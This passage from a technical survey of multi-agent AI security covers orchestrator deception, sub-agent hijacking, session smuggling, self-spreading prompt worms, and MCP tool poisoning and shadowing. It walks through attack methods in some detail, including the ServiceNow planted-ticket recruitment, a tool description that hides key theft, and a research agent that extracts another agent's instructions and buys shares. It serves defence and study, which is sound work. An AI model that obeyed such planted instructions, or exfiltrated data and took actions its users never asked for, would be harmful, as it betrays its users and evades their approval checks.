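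Orchestrators acted on the risky answer in an average of 72.0% of runs where another sub-agent had contradicted it, but this average gives all 16 systems equal weight. They did so in 760 runs overall, which implies only about 1,050 contradicted runs in total, so some systems' rates may rest on a few dozen runs or fewer. The link Mao and colleagues draw between this failure and low final damage holds for the two Kimi models under one harness, but across all 16 systems the two measures are barely correlated (0.14).

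Consulting all four sub-agents reduced the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But when one sub-agent recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks and determined the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

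The researchers tried three defences, all with a single orchestrator model, Minimax-M3:

- **Hiding the labels** improved 20 of 24 measurements. The score for final harm nevertheless got slightly worse under two of the three harnesses.
- **Proving that the labels were genuine** made final harm worse under all three, though under one of them the change was tiny (16.7 to 16.9).
- **Requiring a check before any change** helped on most measures under two harnesses and hurt on most under the third, where the orchestrator seldom received a safer answer to check against.

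Under the OpenCode harness, the average time per task rose from 153 seconds to 270 with hidden labels and to 341 with the compulsory check.

The poor result for genuine labels makes sense because a proof of identity, like a signature on a message, does not show whether someone has misled the agent. If an orchestrator already favours its own family, the proof gives a hijacked family member more influence.

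The accounts-payable assistant can avoid most of this, because its developer knows all three sub-agents and can write into the code which one makes payments. The orchestrator then never has to judge a sub-agent by its label. A system that finds its agents through a public registry can't be set up this way.

### Takeover of the orchestrator's software

An orchestrator is also an ordinary program on a server, so an attacker can compromise it without having to fool a model. Someone who steals an administrator's password or exploits a flaw in the framework can rewrite the orchestrator's instructions, change its list of sub-agents or edit the payment list after the clerk has approved it.

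The experiments above don't measure how often this happens, because their setups exclude it. Triedman and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the agents, and Mao and colleagues hold the harness and its permissions fixed. The defences are the same as for any important server, such as installing software updates promptly, keeping credentials separate and triggering an alarm when a configuration file changes.

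However, one route can lead to another. The Cornell attack gives the attacker control of the machine that runs the agent's code. If the orchestrator runs on the same machine under the same account, an attacker who starts with a false error message can take over the orchestrator's software too. This is a good reason to run generated code in an isolated environment that cannot reach the orchestrator's files.

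### When the orchestrator reasons correctly

Suppose a sub-agent reads a forged document, treats it as genuine and reports its contents as fact. The orchestrator reasons correctly from that report but reaches a false conclusion. Does this count as orchestrator compromise?

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this situation on 2026 models in two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex. The researchers invented short stories, so that no model could know the facts beforehand, and wrote 180 questions with two possible answers each. A store of files contained the true answer and one or more forged records that contradicted it. Every forgery in the table below carried two clues: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that all genuine records had.

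In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads and reports | Equally strong sub-agent reads and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
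| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | 122 | Not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

Wang and Mannby's main claim is that a strong orchestrator becomes about as easy to fool as the weak agent it relies on. They base this on cases like those in the first three rows, but the last two rows show the claim's limits. Codex's orchestrator fell for the correction notice almost every time, even without a sub-agent. When both clues were removed from that notice, both products failed in nearly every run, whether the orchestrator or a sub-agent read it. Delegation is harmful when a careful agent would catch the forgery but a less careful one reads it instead.

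Even in the first three rows, the orchestrator did not always reason correctly. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it detected the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing line in only 96 runs, and in 21 of those Opus still gave the wrong answer.

In a separate simulation that isolates the case better, a live attacker misled a worker agent, which then wrote a report for an aggregator, the agent that produces the final answer. The aggregator saw neither the attacker nor the original record. Five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, served as the aggregator and repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were wrong as often as before.

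"Deceived" describes such an orchestrator better than "compromised", because its model, instructions and software are as the developer left them. The incident still belongs in this class, since the attacker determined the combined result. But an engineer who hears "compromised" will look for an intruder, change the passwords and reinstall the software. None of these steps removes the forged record from the store, so the next run will produce the same wrong answer.

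An orchestrator can guard against deception by checking the evidence behind a sub-agent's answer. In a smaller test with one of the real products, the delegated system gave the wrong answer in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut that to 3, and simply warning that the store might be unreliable cut it to 1. When the orchestrator had to read the record itself, there were no errors. Forty runs each are too few to rank the three measures. Reading the record again gives up some of the savings from using a cheap sub-agent, and a general warning could lead the orchestrator to reject genuine corrections.

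The accounts-payable assistant's orchestrator should receive the invoice itself, or at least the relevant lines word for word, together with the supplier's database entry. This exposes the orchestrator to more untrusted text, which increases the risk of prompt injection. A conventional program that compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the database avoids this trade-off, because it has no natural-language instructions that injected text could override.

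### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A false report works by changing the plan partway through, so one defence is to finish the plan before any untrusted text arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes plan-then-execute agents, which work this way. A trusted planner sees only the user's request and sets in advance the tool calls the task needs. The agent then reads emails and web pages while a monitor compares each call with the plan.

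*PlanGuard* (2026) presents a looser version. An isolated planner turns the user's instruction into a set of reference actions, and the system compares the agent's attempted actions with them. Planted text never reaches the planner, so it cannot affect the reference. A second stage allows departures from the reference if it judges that they show no malicious intent. This keeps the agent useful when it makes an innocent mistake, but it brings back a judgement that an attacker can try to influence.

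The same difficulty affects the whole approach of fixing a path or graph for the agent to follow. *APEX* (2026) discusses two such defences, DRIFT and IPIGuard. When a task has a legitimate reason to leave the path, the system must either refuse, which leaves the task undone, or decide on the spot, using context that the attacker may have shaped.

The accounts-payable assistant is well suited to a fixed plan. In each run, it reads the mail, checks new suppliers, draws up the payment list, waits for the clerk to approve it and makes one payment per approved line. A fake error that calls for the payments agent would not trigger a payment, because the monitor blocks payments before approval. As the round-robin result suggests, the plan also has to cover the account numbers and amounts, because otherwise the payments agent could run on schedule and still pay the wrong person.

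As a result, some invoices will need a human. If a supplier sends a link to an online portal where the plan expects an attachment, the run stops and the clerk handles it. This is a minor inconvenience for routine invoices. The same design would make a research assistant lose most of its usefulness, because its next step depends on what it has just read.

A security check inside one agent can miss attacks that arrive by another route. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, the web agent had its own security check for web content, but the attack got past it inside a web address in the user's request. Trail of Bits therefore recommends putting such checks in the orchestration layer, as ordinary code that applies to every agent, and recording the source of each piece of text as it moves through the system.

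### Separating control from data

A planted instruction can change the orchestrator's plan or, if the plan is fixed, the values that go into it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, deals with both problems. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works before proposing an extension.

CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can return only the values the program requires, such as a name or an amount. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

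If the accounts-payable assistant worked this way, an instruction in an invoice to pay someone else could not add a payment, because the quarantined model cannot write to the program. The worst the model could do is return a false account number. That number would carry a tag showing it came from an email, and a policy could refuse any payment whose account number did not come from the supplier database.

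Choosing the policy is where much of the cost lies. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule as an example:

**AG**(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that depends on an untrusted source. The rule is therefore that the system must never send money if either the recipient or the amount is tainted. This would stop the accounts-payable assistant from paying any invoice, since the amount always comes from a stranger's email. The company would have to make an exception for amounts that the clerk has approved, and the protection would then depend on how carefully the clerk checks them.

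CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so it may not block a forbidden job until the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the check will sometimes reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a related objection, that even restricted Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse before they run.

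*APEX* points out that a system that keeps untrusted data away from the deciding component cannot express a task whose plan depends on what that data contains. Such a system can handle "Pay the invoices in this mailbox", for example, but not "Do whatever this supplier's email asks, within reason".

How much usefulness a company would lose therefore depends on its own mix of jobs, so a general benchmark score won't show it. The company could run a month of past invoices through the assistant with and without the restrictions, and count how many the restricted version cannot finish. It should add planted errors and false account numbers to the same batch to see how many incorrect payments result.

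Neither defence would have prevented the wrong answers in Wang and Mannby's experiment. The plan was to look up a fact and report it, and the system did so. CaMeL would have tagged the answer as untrusted, but it would have given every record in the store, forged or genuine, the same tag.

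## Sub-agent hijacking

In sub-agent hijacking, a legitimate worker follows an attacker's instructions while keeping its identity, credentials and place in the workflow. For example, a hijacked mail reader in the accounts-payable assistant still logs in with its own credentials, opens the same mailbox and reports to the orchestrator on time, but its report may give the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. Controls that check only which agent is acting will not detect the hijack.

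An attacker can hijack a worker by breaking into the server it runs on, but text that the worker reads is often enough.

### Sorting the cases

Suppose the clerk finds a wrong account number on the payment list and traces it to the mail reader's report. Asking the following four questions in order identifies what happened.

1. **Did the mail reader send the report that arrived?** If it sent a different one, someone tampered with the message in transit. If it sent none, someone impersonated it.
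2. **Was the mail reader working for the company before the incident?** If it served an attacker from the start, the company admitted a malicious agent from outside. If one attacker runs several such agents and passes them off as independent, this is a Sybil attack.
3. **Did it do something other than its assigned job?** If it correctly copied the number from a forged invoice, it did its job and the forger deceived it.
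4. **Did an attacker cause the departure?** If not, this is a plain error, such as a misread digit. If so, the attacker hijacked the mail reader.

The answer determines what to repair first.

| What happened | First repair |
|---|---|
| Tampering in transit | Sign the messages between agents |
| Impersonation | Revoke the stolen credentials or close the gap in the login |
| Malicious agent from outside | Disconnect it and review how it got in |
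| Sybil attack | Count owners instead of agents when several agents agree |
| Deception | Compare invoices with the supplier database |
| Plain error | Add a check by a conventional program |
| Hijacking | Delete the planted text from the mailbox and from every memory that holds a copy |

A hijacked sub-agent and one that made an ordinary mistake can send the same report. The difference lies in what the sub-agent read beforehand, so a company that keeps only its agents' reports can't tell the two apart.

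The test applies to one agent at a time, and one incident can contain several cases. *One Agent to Rule Them All* describes an outsourced agent whose agent card contains text that ends up in the delegating agent's instructions. The outsourced agent is malicious from the start, and the attacker uses it to hijack the legitimate delegating agent.

Security companies don't always separate these cases. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* covers both attacks in a single entry, which it defines as agents acting under another identity. But session smuggling, described below, doesn't require acting under another identity, so better identity checks would not stop it.

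A worker that an attacker has only deceived does not count as hijacked, even if the orchestrator that relies on its report counts as compromised.

### Planted content, memory and peers

The most straightforward way to hijack a sub-agent is indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker can plant an instruction in an invoice. When a sub-agent that handles email reads the invoice, the instruction enters its context alongside the orchestrator's assignment, and the model may carry it out as part of that assignment.

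Planted instructions that reach a memory store can hijack a worker on a later run, just as they can mislead an orchestrator. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an extreme version on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer. OpenClaw loads a set of text files into the agent's instructions at the start of every session, without checking who wrote them. An attacker who gets the agent to edit one of those files gains control of instructions that the agent will load in every later session.

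*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) generalizes from attacks that persist in files, arguing that reading can be more dangerous than writing. Traditional data integrity models focus mainly on who can write to a file, since a program that reads a bad file is usually unharmed. An agent, however, takes in instructions by reading. In the accounts-payable assistant, the payments agent can read the shared memory, although it hardly needs to, and this exposes it to anything the mail reader has stored there.

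An attacker can also use a hijacked agent to send instructions to other agents. The hijacked mail reader can tell the orchestrator that the payments agent must first update a supplier's details, and the orchestrator may pass that instruction on to the payments agent. The peer-agent experiments showed that models often follow instructions from another agent even when they refuse the same request from a user or a document.

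### Session smuggling

An outside agent can also hijack a worker during a long conversation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in October 2025 and named it agent session smuggling. The attack works because an A2A session can stay open for many messages, and each side retains the earlier messages.

Suppose the web researcher uses A2A to ask an outside agent for a credit report on a new supplier. The attack would go as follows:

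1. The web researcher opens a session and sends its request.
2. The outside agent keeps the task open and sends messages that look like follow-up questions or processing requirements.
3. The web researcher answers the questions or carries out the requirements.
4. The outside agent returns the credit report, and the task ends normally.

The clerk would normally see only the report.

Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant delegated a request for market news to a malicious research assistant. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions until the financial assistant had revealed its chat history, instructions and tool details. The assistant's log contains 17 entries between the request and the final answer, none of which the user asked for. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares on the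 user's account. This required knowing which tools the financial assistant had, which the first attack could have revealed.

These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rates and had not seen real attackers use it. Unit 42 also stresses that this is not a flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation carries the same risk. Unlike a poisoned document, a malicious agent can read the victim's replies and change its approach.

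The victim in Unit 42's demonstrations is the agent that delegated the work. If that agent coordinates the whole system, the result is orchestrator compromise. The web researcher would instead be a hijacked sub-agent, because it works for an orchestrator and delegates only part of its own job.

### Up, sideways and out

Harm from a hijacked worker can spread in three directions. It spreads upward when the orchestrator relies on the worker's false report, as the aggregators did in Wang and Mannby's simulation.

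A hijacked worker can hijack or recruit other workers, or it can use a tool that affects the outside world, such as a payment interface or an email account. Many attacks need the first step to make the second possible. In Lee and Tiwari's data-theft experiment, for instance, the attacker needed three agents: one that read the planted document, one that had access to the private records and one that could run the code that sent them out.

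### The ServiceNow case

Sideways movement between agents can turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests such as IT support tickets, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could use one of these agents to recruit another (The Hacker News, November 2025).

AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised and summarised tickets. The other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack went like this:

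1. The ordinary user opened a ticket whose description contained planted instructions. They told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a second, restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the ticket.
3. The categorising agent read the instructions and recruited the record-keeping agent through a discovery feature that finds the most suitable agent for a job.
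4. The record-keeping agent copied the restricted contents into the first ticket.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read them.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the planted text sits in a record until someone else's agent reads it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give administrator rights to a user and to email record contents to an outside address.

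This attack was only partly a case of a weak agent borrowing a stronger agent's privileges. The categorising agent could not change records itself, so it recruited another agent that could. But the right to open the restricted ticket, which the person who planted the text lacked, came from the administrator, because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation.

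Keeping the agents in different teams would have prevented the recruitment. Even if the recruitment had succeeded, limiting the run to what it needed to categorise that one ticket would have prevented access to the restricted ticket.

Three defaults made the attack possible: the underlying model supported discovery, agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team, and newly published agents were discoverable. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

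AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, and it doesn't say in its account how many attempts failed. The settings it describes date from 2025. But the weakness exists whatever the exact success rate. A company can check in an afternoon which of its agents can find each other, and whether any of them read text from people who shouldn't be giving them orders.

### Prompts that copy themselves

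Each agent hijacked by a self-replicating prompt passes it to the next, so the prompt doesn't need a discovery feature to spread. Lee and Tiwari compared such prompts with ordinary planted instructions in a chain of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

When the agents could read the full message history, self-replicating instructions raised the success rate of scams, malware links and false content by about 14% for GPT-4o and 209% for GPT-3.5. They helped less with data theft. As the chain grew, ordinary instructions did about 8% better than self-replicating ones, probably because each agent also had to copy the prompt and could fail at it. When agents could see only part of the history, ordinary instructions rarely got past the second agent, and only self-replicating ones worked further along the chain.

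The failures also differed between models. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the planted prompt, but once hijacked, it copied the prompt more accurately and carried out the malicious task more reliably. A more capable model can therefore be harder to hijack but more useful to the attacker if the hijacking succeeds.

In a second experiment, 10 to 50 agents lived in a simulated town and talked in random pairs. The researchers hijacked one agent by overwriting its instructions. All ten agents in the smallest town were infected after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. Lee and Tiwari describe the spread as more efficient, relative to population size, in larger populations. Some of that effect is expected because, if each agent meets one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each time. Ten agents therefore need at least four turns and 50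 need at least six, so the minimum grows more slowly than the population.

Each resident recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model judged them to be. The infection spread fast when the planted prompt also inflated its own importance score, but soon died out otherwise. Defenders can therefore use ordinary code to decide what an agent recalls, instead of a model that has just read the attacker's text.

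These experiments used 2024 models and artificial settings. Zhang and colleagues came closer to current practice by testing unmodified OpenClaw software with five models on a private network. They spread the infection through web pages, add-on "skills" from a public marketplace, and direct messages. They used three kinds of malicious task. Of 2,250 attempts, 63% succeeded. The rate for skills was 82%, so if each route had the same number of attempts, the other two averaged about 54%.

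The infection spread up to five agents from its starting point. It faded mainly when agents passed it on as a message, because each model reworded the text slightly and the instructions lost detail. An attacker can avoid this loss by passing on a link to a fixed page instead.

Zhang and colleagues attacked independent agents that belonged to different people and had no shared orchestrator. The result applies to workers in one system only if they have similar powers, such as editing the files that hold their own instructions. A worker whose instructions are read-only could still pass on a planted message, but it would start its next session without that message.

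### Changing messages on the way

An attacker who can alter messages between agents doesn't have to hijack either agent. For example, the mail reader sends the correct account number, but the attacker changes it before it reaches the orchestrator. This requires access to the network or the message queue, which is harder to get than access to an invoice mailbox that anyone can email.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tests how false answers affect a manager agent. The tests include two methods from earlier research on this kind of attack, AiTM and MAST, but use them only to write false answers, which workers under the attacker's control then send. No messages are altered in transit, so the results measure the effect of a false message once it arrives, but not how easily an attacker could insert it.

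In one setup, ten workers answered the same question and two of them were malicious. The manager discarded answers that looked like prompt injection and summarised the rest. AiTM produced a wrong final answer in 21% to 29% of tasks, depending on the subject, and MAST did so in 11% to 23%.

An attacker can benefit from reading messages without changing them. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that adapts its false answers to the manager. Against the same setup, it succeeded in 44% to 51% of tasks when the attacker had no inside information, and in 58% to 64% when the attacker could see the honest workers' answers. A signature would reveal tampering but would not hide a message's contents, so messages that cross a network also need encryption.

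### How the manager combines answers

Wang and colleagues mainly study how a manager agent should respond when some of its worker agents give deceptive answers. In their system, the manager splits a task into subtasks and gives each one to a group of workers with the same role. The workers answer separately, and an aggregation rule turns their answers into one. They ran 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with workers running on a mix of six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

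They assumed an attacker who could make the malicious workers output anything. Their attack has a model write several false answers, tries them on a copy of the manager, has another model explain why they worked or failed, and improves the best ones. It repeats this for 15 rounds.

With only one worker per subtask, the attack succeeded every time. This is almost true by definition, since the manager uses the only answer it gets and the attacker wrote it. The accounts-payable assistant is also set up this way, with one mail reader.

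With ten workers, two of them malicious, the outcome depended on the rule:

- **Summarising all the answers** let the attack through often. In the news tasks, an attacker with no inside information produced a wrong final answer 61% of the time and the exact answer they wanted 49% of the time.
- **Choosing the most confident answer, or the one that other models scored highest,** was also unsafe, because a false answer can sound confident and well argued. Across the existing rules, the attack's success rate reached 100% in the worst cases.
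- **Choosing the answer that agrees best with the others** reduced success to almost zero. Wang and colleagues call this rule SecMAS.

SecMAS converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing. Suppose there are *m* workers, of whom at most *f* are malicious. The score of answer *r*ₖ is the sum of its similarities to its *m* − *f* − 2 closest neighbours:

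*S*(*r*ₖ) = Σ cos(**e**ₖ, **e**ₗ), summed over those neighbours *l*

The highest-scoring answer wins. With ten workers and *f* = 2, each answer needs six neighbours. Two colluding workers can each provide one neighbour for the other, but each still needs five honest answers close to its own.

The rule kept working when three of the ten workers were malicious. It failed when the designers set *f* to 1 but two workers were malicious. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest setting *f* to *m*/2 − 1 when the number of malicious workers is unknown, which is 4 for a group of ten.

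They also prove a guarantee. If the honest answers all have a similarity of more than 1 − *ε* to the truth, the chosen answer has a similarity of more than 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2) / (*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results, so the case for SecMAS rests on the experiments. For ten workers and *f* = 2, *C*² is about 10.2, so if the honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.95, the chosen answer is guaranteed a similarity of only 0.49. With the suggested *f* = 4, *C*² is 25 and the guaranteed similarity falls below zero, which offers no practical protection.

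Those experiments have two gaps that matter for the accounts-payable assistant. First, the attacker's false answers differed substantially from the truth. Two payment reports that differ by one digit in the account number would have almost the same embedding, so SecMAS could easily pick the wrong one. A company should compare account numbers exactly and use semantic similarity only for open-ended answers.

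Second, the attacker controlled a fixed minority of workers. Agents that read the same text tend to fail together, so one poisoned invoice might hijack seven of ten mail readers, so that the false answer has the most support. Using different models should help, and the attack became less effective as the researchers increased the number of models from two to eight. Ten workers also cost about ten times as much as one, which is hard to justify for reading an invoice when a database lookup would catch the fraud.

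### Preventing the hijack and limiting the harm

No defence reliably stops a model from following planted text, so most of the useful measures limit what a hijacked worker can do.

| Defence | Does it prevent the hijack? | Does it limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping strangers' text away from the worker | Yes, by that route | Not if the attacker finds another route |
| Permissions scoped to the subtask | No | Yes |
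| Short-lived delegated credentials | No | Yes |
| Checks on results | No | Yes, if they come before the action |
| Isolated memory | Not the first one, but it can prevent later ones | Yes |
| Comparing messages with the original task | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Approval through a separate channel | No | Yes |
| Signed identities | No | No, although they stop impersonation |

**Scoped permissions** give a worker only the permissions its current subtask requires. A role such as "payments agent" is too broad, because it covers every payment the company might make. When the clerk approves an invoice for €1,200, the payments agent needs permission only to pay €1,200 to one supplier once.

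**Short-lived delegated credentials** put that limit into practice. After the clerk's approval, an ordinary program issues a token that names the payments agent, the invoice, the supplier's account, the amount and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes later. The bank's interface accepts any valid account number, so the company would need its own gateway in front of it to check each payment against the token. A hijacked payments agent could then fail to pay the supplier, but it could not pay anyone else. Pillar Security similarly recommends scoped tokens at every handoff, with the agent's identity tied to the action.

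If the orchestrator can request any token it likes, an attacker who deceives the orchestrator gets a valid one. The program that issues tokens should therefore rely on the clerk's approval and the supplier database, and ignore the agents' explanations. The short lifetime helps only against later misuse, such as use of a stolen token. An agent the attacker already controls can do a lot of damage in five minutes if the token grants too much access.

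**Checks on results** catch a false report before anyone acts on it. Comparing account numbers with the supplier database is one such check. A second worker, a rule like SecMAS or a person can check summaries and judgements.

**Isolated memory** stops one hijack from causing the next. The mail reader could have its own memory store that the payments agent can't read. Files that contain an agent's instructions should be read-only to the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, blocked the worm completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on.

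Unit 42 proposes defending against session smuggling by comparing messages with the original task. The client records what the user asked for and ends the session if the remote agent goes off topic. This should catch a news agent that starts asking for share purchases. It would be less likely to catch a credit-checking agent that asks for a supplier's bank details, because that request is on topic. Lee and Tiwari tried a related measure, labelling each agent's output to show the next agent that it didn't come from the user. The label did little alone but helped considerably when combined with other defences.

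**Approval through a separate channel** means that the approval request reaches the person by a path the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the application or a phone notification. AppOmni recommends a version of this for ServiceNow, where administrators can set powerful tools to wait for a user's review. In the accounts-payable assistant, the approval screen should show the account number the gateway will use and the one in the supplier database. If it shows only the orchestrator's summary, the clerk may approve a payment without seeing the account number the gateway will use.

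Monitoring can support these measures by comparing the task a user requested with the tools the agents used. For example, categorising a ticket shouldn't involve changing someone's access rights. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that harmful coordination between agents can look the same as ordinary cooperation, even to an observer who sees every message. A hijacked mail reader that changes one account number uses the same tools in the same order as an uncompromised one, so only checking the number itself will reveal the change.

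## Tool-ecosystem poisoning

In tool-ecosystem poisoning, the attacker corrupts something the agents rely on and waits for someone to install it or connect to it. For example, an attacker could reach the payments agent through its currency converter instead of an invoice, because whoever publishes the converter package can change what it does.

Two other problems can look like tool poisoning in a log. In tool misuse, the tool works as its maker intended, but the agent uses it harmfully. If a forged invoice leads the payments agent to pay a stranger, the bank's interface has worked correctly and replacing it would not help. The other problem is an ordinary software vulnerability, which is a mistake by an honest maker. The software developer Willison (2025) criticises a notification tool that passes unchecked text to the operating system's command line, where crafted text could run as a command.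 The remedy is to fix the code, and there is no need to look for a culprit.

One incident can involve both a mistake and a poisoned tool. The test suite *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a version of mcp-remote, a client program, with a known flaw that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. A company attacked this way has to update the client and disconnect the server.

### Why a description is part of the attack surface

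A language model has a tool's description in its context whenever it decides what to call. The description is therefore an input to the running system, unlike a library's documentation, which programmers read while they write code but which has no effect when the code runs.

When an MCP client connects to a server, it asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and can describe each one. MCP sets no limit on the description's length or content. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) inspected the code of eleven agent frameworks and found that all of them pass the description to the model unchecked. The server's text can therefore influence the model when it plans, when it fills in a call's arguments, and when the result comes back.

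The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company built a tool that adds two numbers and hid instructions in its description to read the user's private login keys and pass them in an extra argument labelled as a side note. The coding assistant Cursor followed them. It asked the user to confirm the call first, but the confirmation window showed a simplified version that left out the keys.

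Malicious instructions planted in a tool's description have to be written differently from those planted in a tool's result. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and put them into descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because a model tends to act at once on a result, which is the newest text in its context. A description is one of many the model has already read, so an instruction planted there has to specify when it applies.

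The effective poisoned descriptions in these tests combined a trigger, an action and a plausible excuse. Reviewers can look for these elements. For example, there is no reason for a currency converter's description to mention what must happen before a payment.

### Six forms of poisoning

| Form | What the attacker must control | What the agent sees | Where a check could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
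| Hidden instructions in a description | The text a server sends when it lists its tools | A normal tool with odd requirements | When the client loads the list |
| A tool that changes how another is used | The same text, on a server connected alongside a trusted one | A rule about the trusted tool | When the client loads the list, or just before the trusted tool runs |
| A definition altered after approval | The server, or the updates to a package | The new definition, with no sign that it is new | When the client compares it with the approved version |
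| A poisoned result | The tool's code or its server | A false answer, or instructions beside a true one | Between the tool and the agent |
| A malicious package or skill | Something the victim installs | A working tool, or a set of instructions | Before installation and while the code runs |
| A corrupted registry or discovery service | One listing, or the service itself | A plausible listing | When someone compares the listing with the maker's own site |

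Invariant Labs showed that one tool's description can change how an agent uses another tool, an attack it calls shadowing. It connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending emails and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a claim that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a different address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, so a log of tool calls would have listed only the trusted one.

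In the accounts-payable assistant, the converter's description could include a claim that foreign payments must go through a clearing account. The payments agent might comply, because it has the converter and the payment interface in the same context. Dividing the work between agents helps because the mail reader and the web researcher never load the converter's description. Giving the converter its own agent would also keep the description away from the payments agent, although the payments agent would still receive the new agent's reports.

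A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition after approval. Some clients ask the user to approve a tool at installation, but the server can send a different description later. In the configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the client fetched the tool list at most once per session, and no framework compared it with the previous list. The client would therefore load an instruction added between sessions without flagging the change.

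Poisoned results overlap with indirect prompt injection, but a result counts as tool poisoning only if the attacker controls the tool or its server. A malicious web page returned by a legitimate search tool does not count. A poisoned result doesn't need to contain instructions. For example, an attacker's currency converter could return a slightly wrong exchange rate, which a filter for planted instructions would miss.

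A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A malicious package can do harm through code alone, but a malicious skill can do harm through its text, its code or both.

Attackers can abuse a registry without breaking into it by publishing under a name that resembles a trusted one. An attacker who controlled the registry could do more, such as sending everyone who looks up a genuine tool to a false address. Services that help agents find each other through Agent Cards have the same weakness.

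### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

In July 2025, Trail of Bits published a set of small demonstrations called pajaMAS, which include the reproduction of the Cornell attack and the false user preference described earlier. In the malicious-tool demonstration, the web-browsing agent has an extra tool named "safely_parse_web_search_results". The name sounds like a precaution, so the agent uses the tool without being asked. When the tool processes certain content, it adds malicious instructions to the agent's response, and the system then runs the attacker's code.

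A tester who tried this tool on ordinary search results would see it work properly, because the harmful behaviour needs a trigger. The tool's name is also visible to everyone, unlike the hidden text in Invariant Labs' example. Trail of Bits attributes the agent's trust to the name but doesn't report testing the same tool under a neutral name, so the size of the name's effect is unknown.

Two other demonstrations use tools that work as intended. In one, the web agent reads a page that plants a false preference in its memory, then a page of medical records, then a page with unfinished code. The web agent completes the code using the medical records and sends it to the code-running agent, which transmits the records to the attacker. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

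The remaining demonstration exploits a cycle. The code-running agent can create web pages, the web agent can visit them, and the web agent can call the code-running agent. A first page causes the code-running agent to create a second page, which the web agent then visits. The second page plants a preference for running any code found on a website. When the user later asks about a third page, the web agent has the code-running agent execute the code on that page.

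Both are tool misuse by the definition above. Vetting the browser and the code runner would not have prevented them, since neither tool is malicious. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding such cycles and removing a system's ability to send data out while it has access to untrusted content.

### What the benchmarks measured

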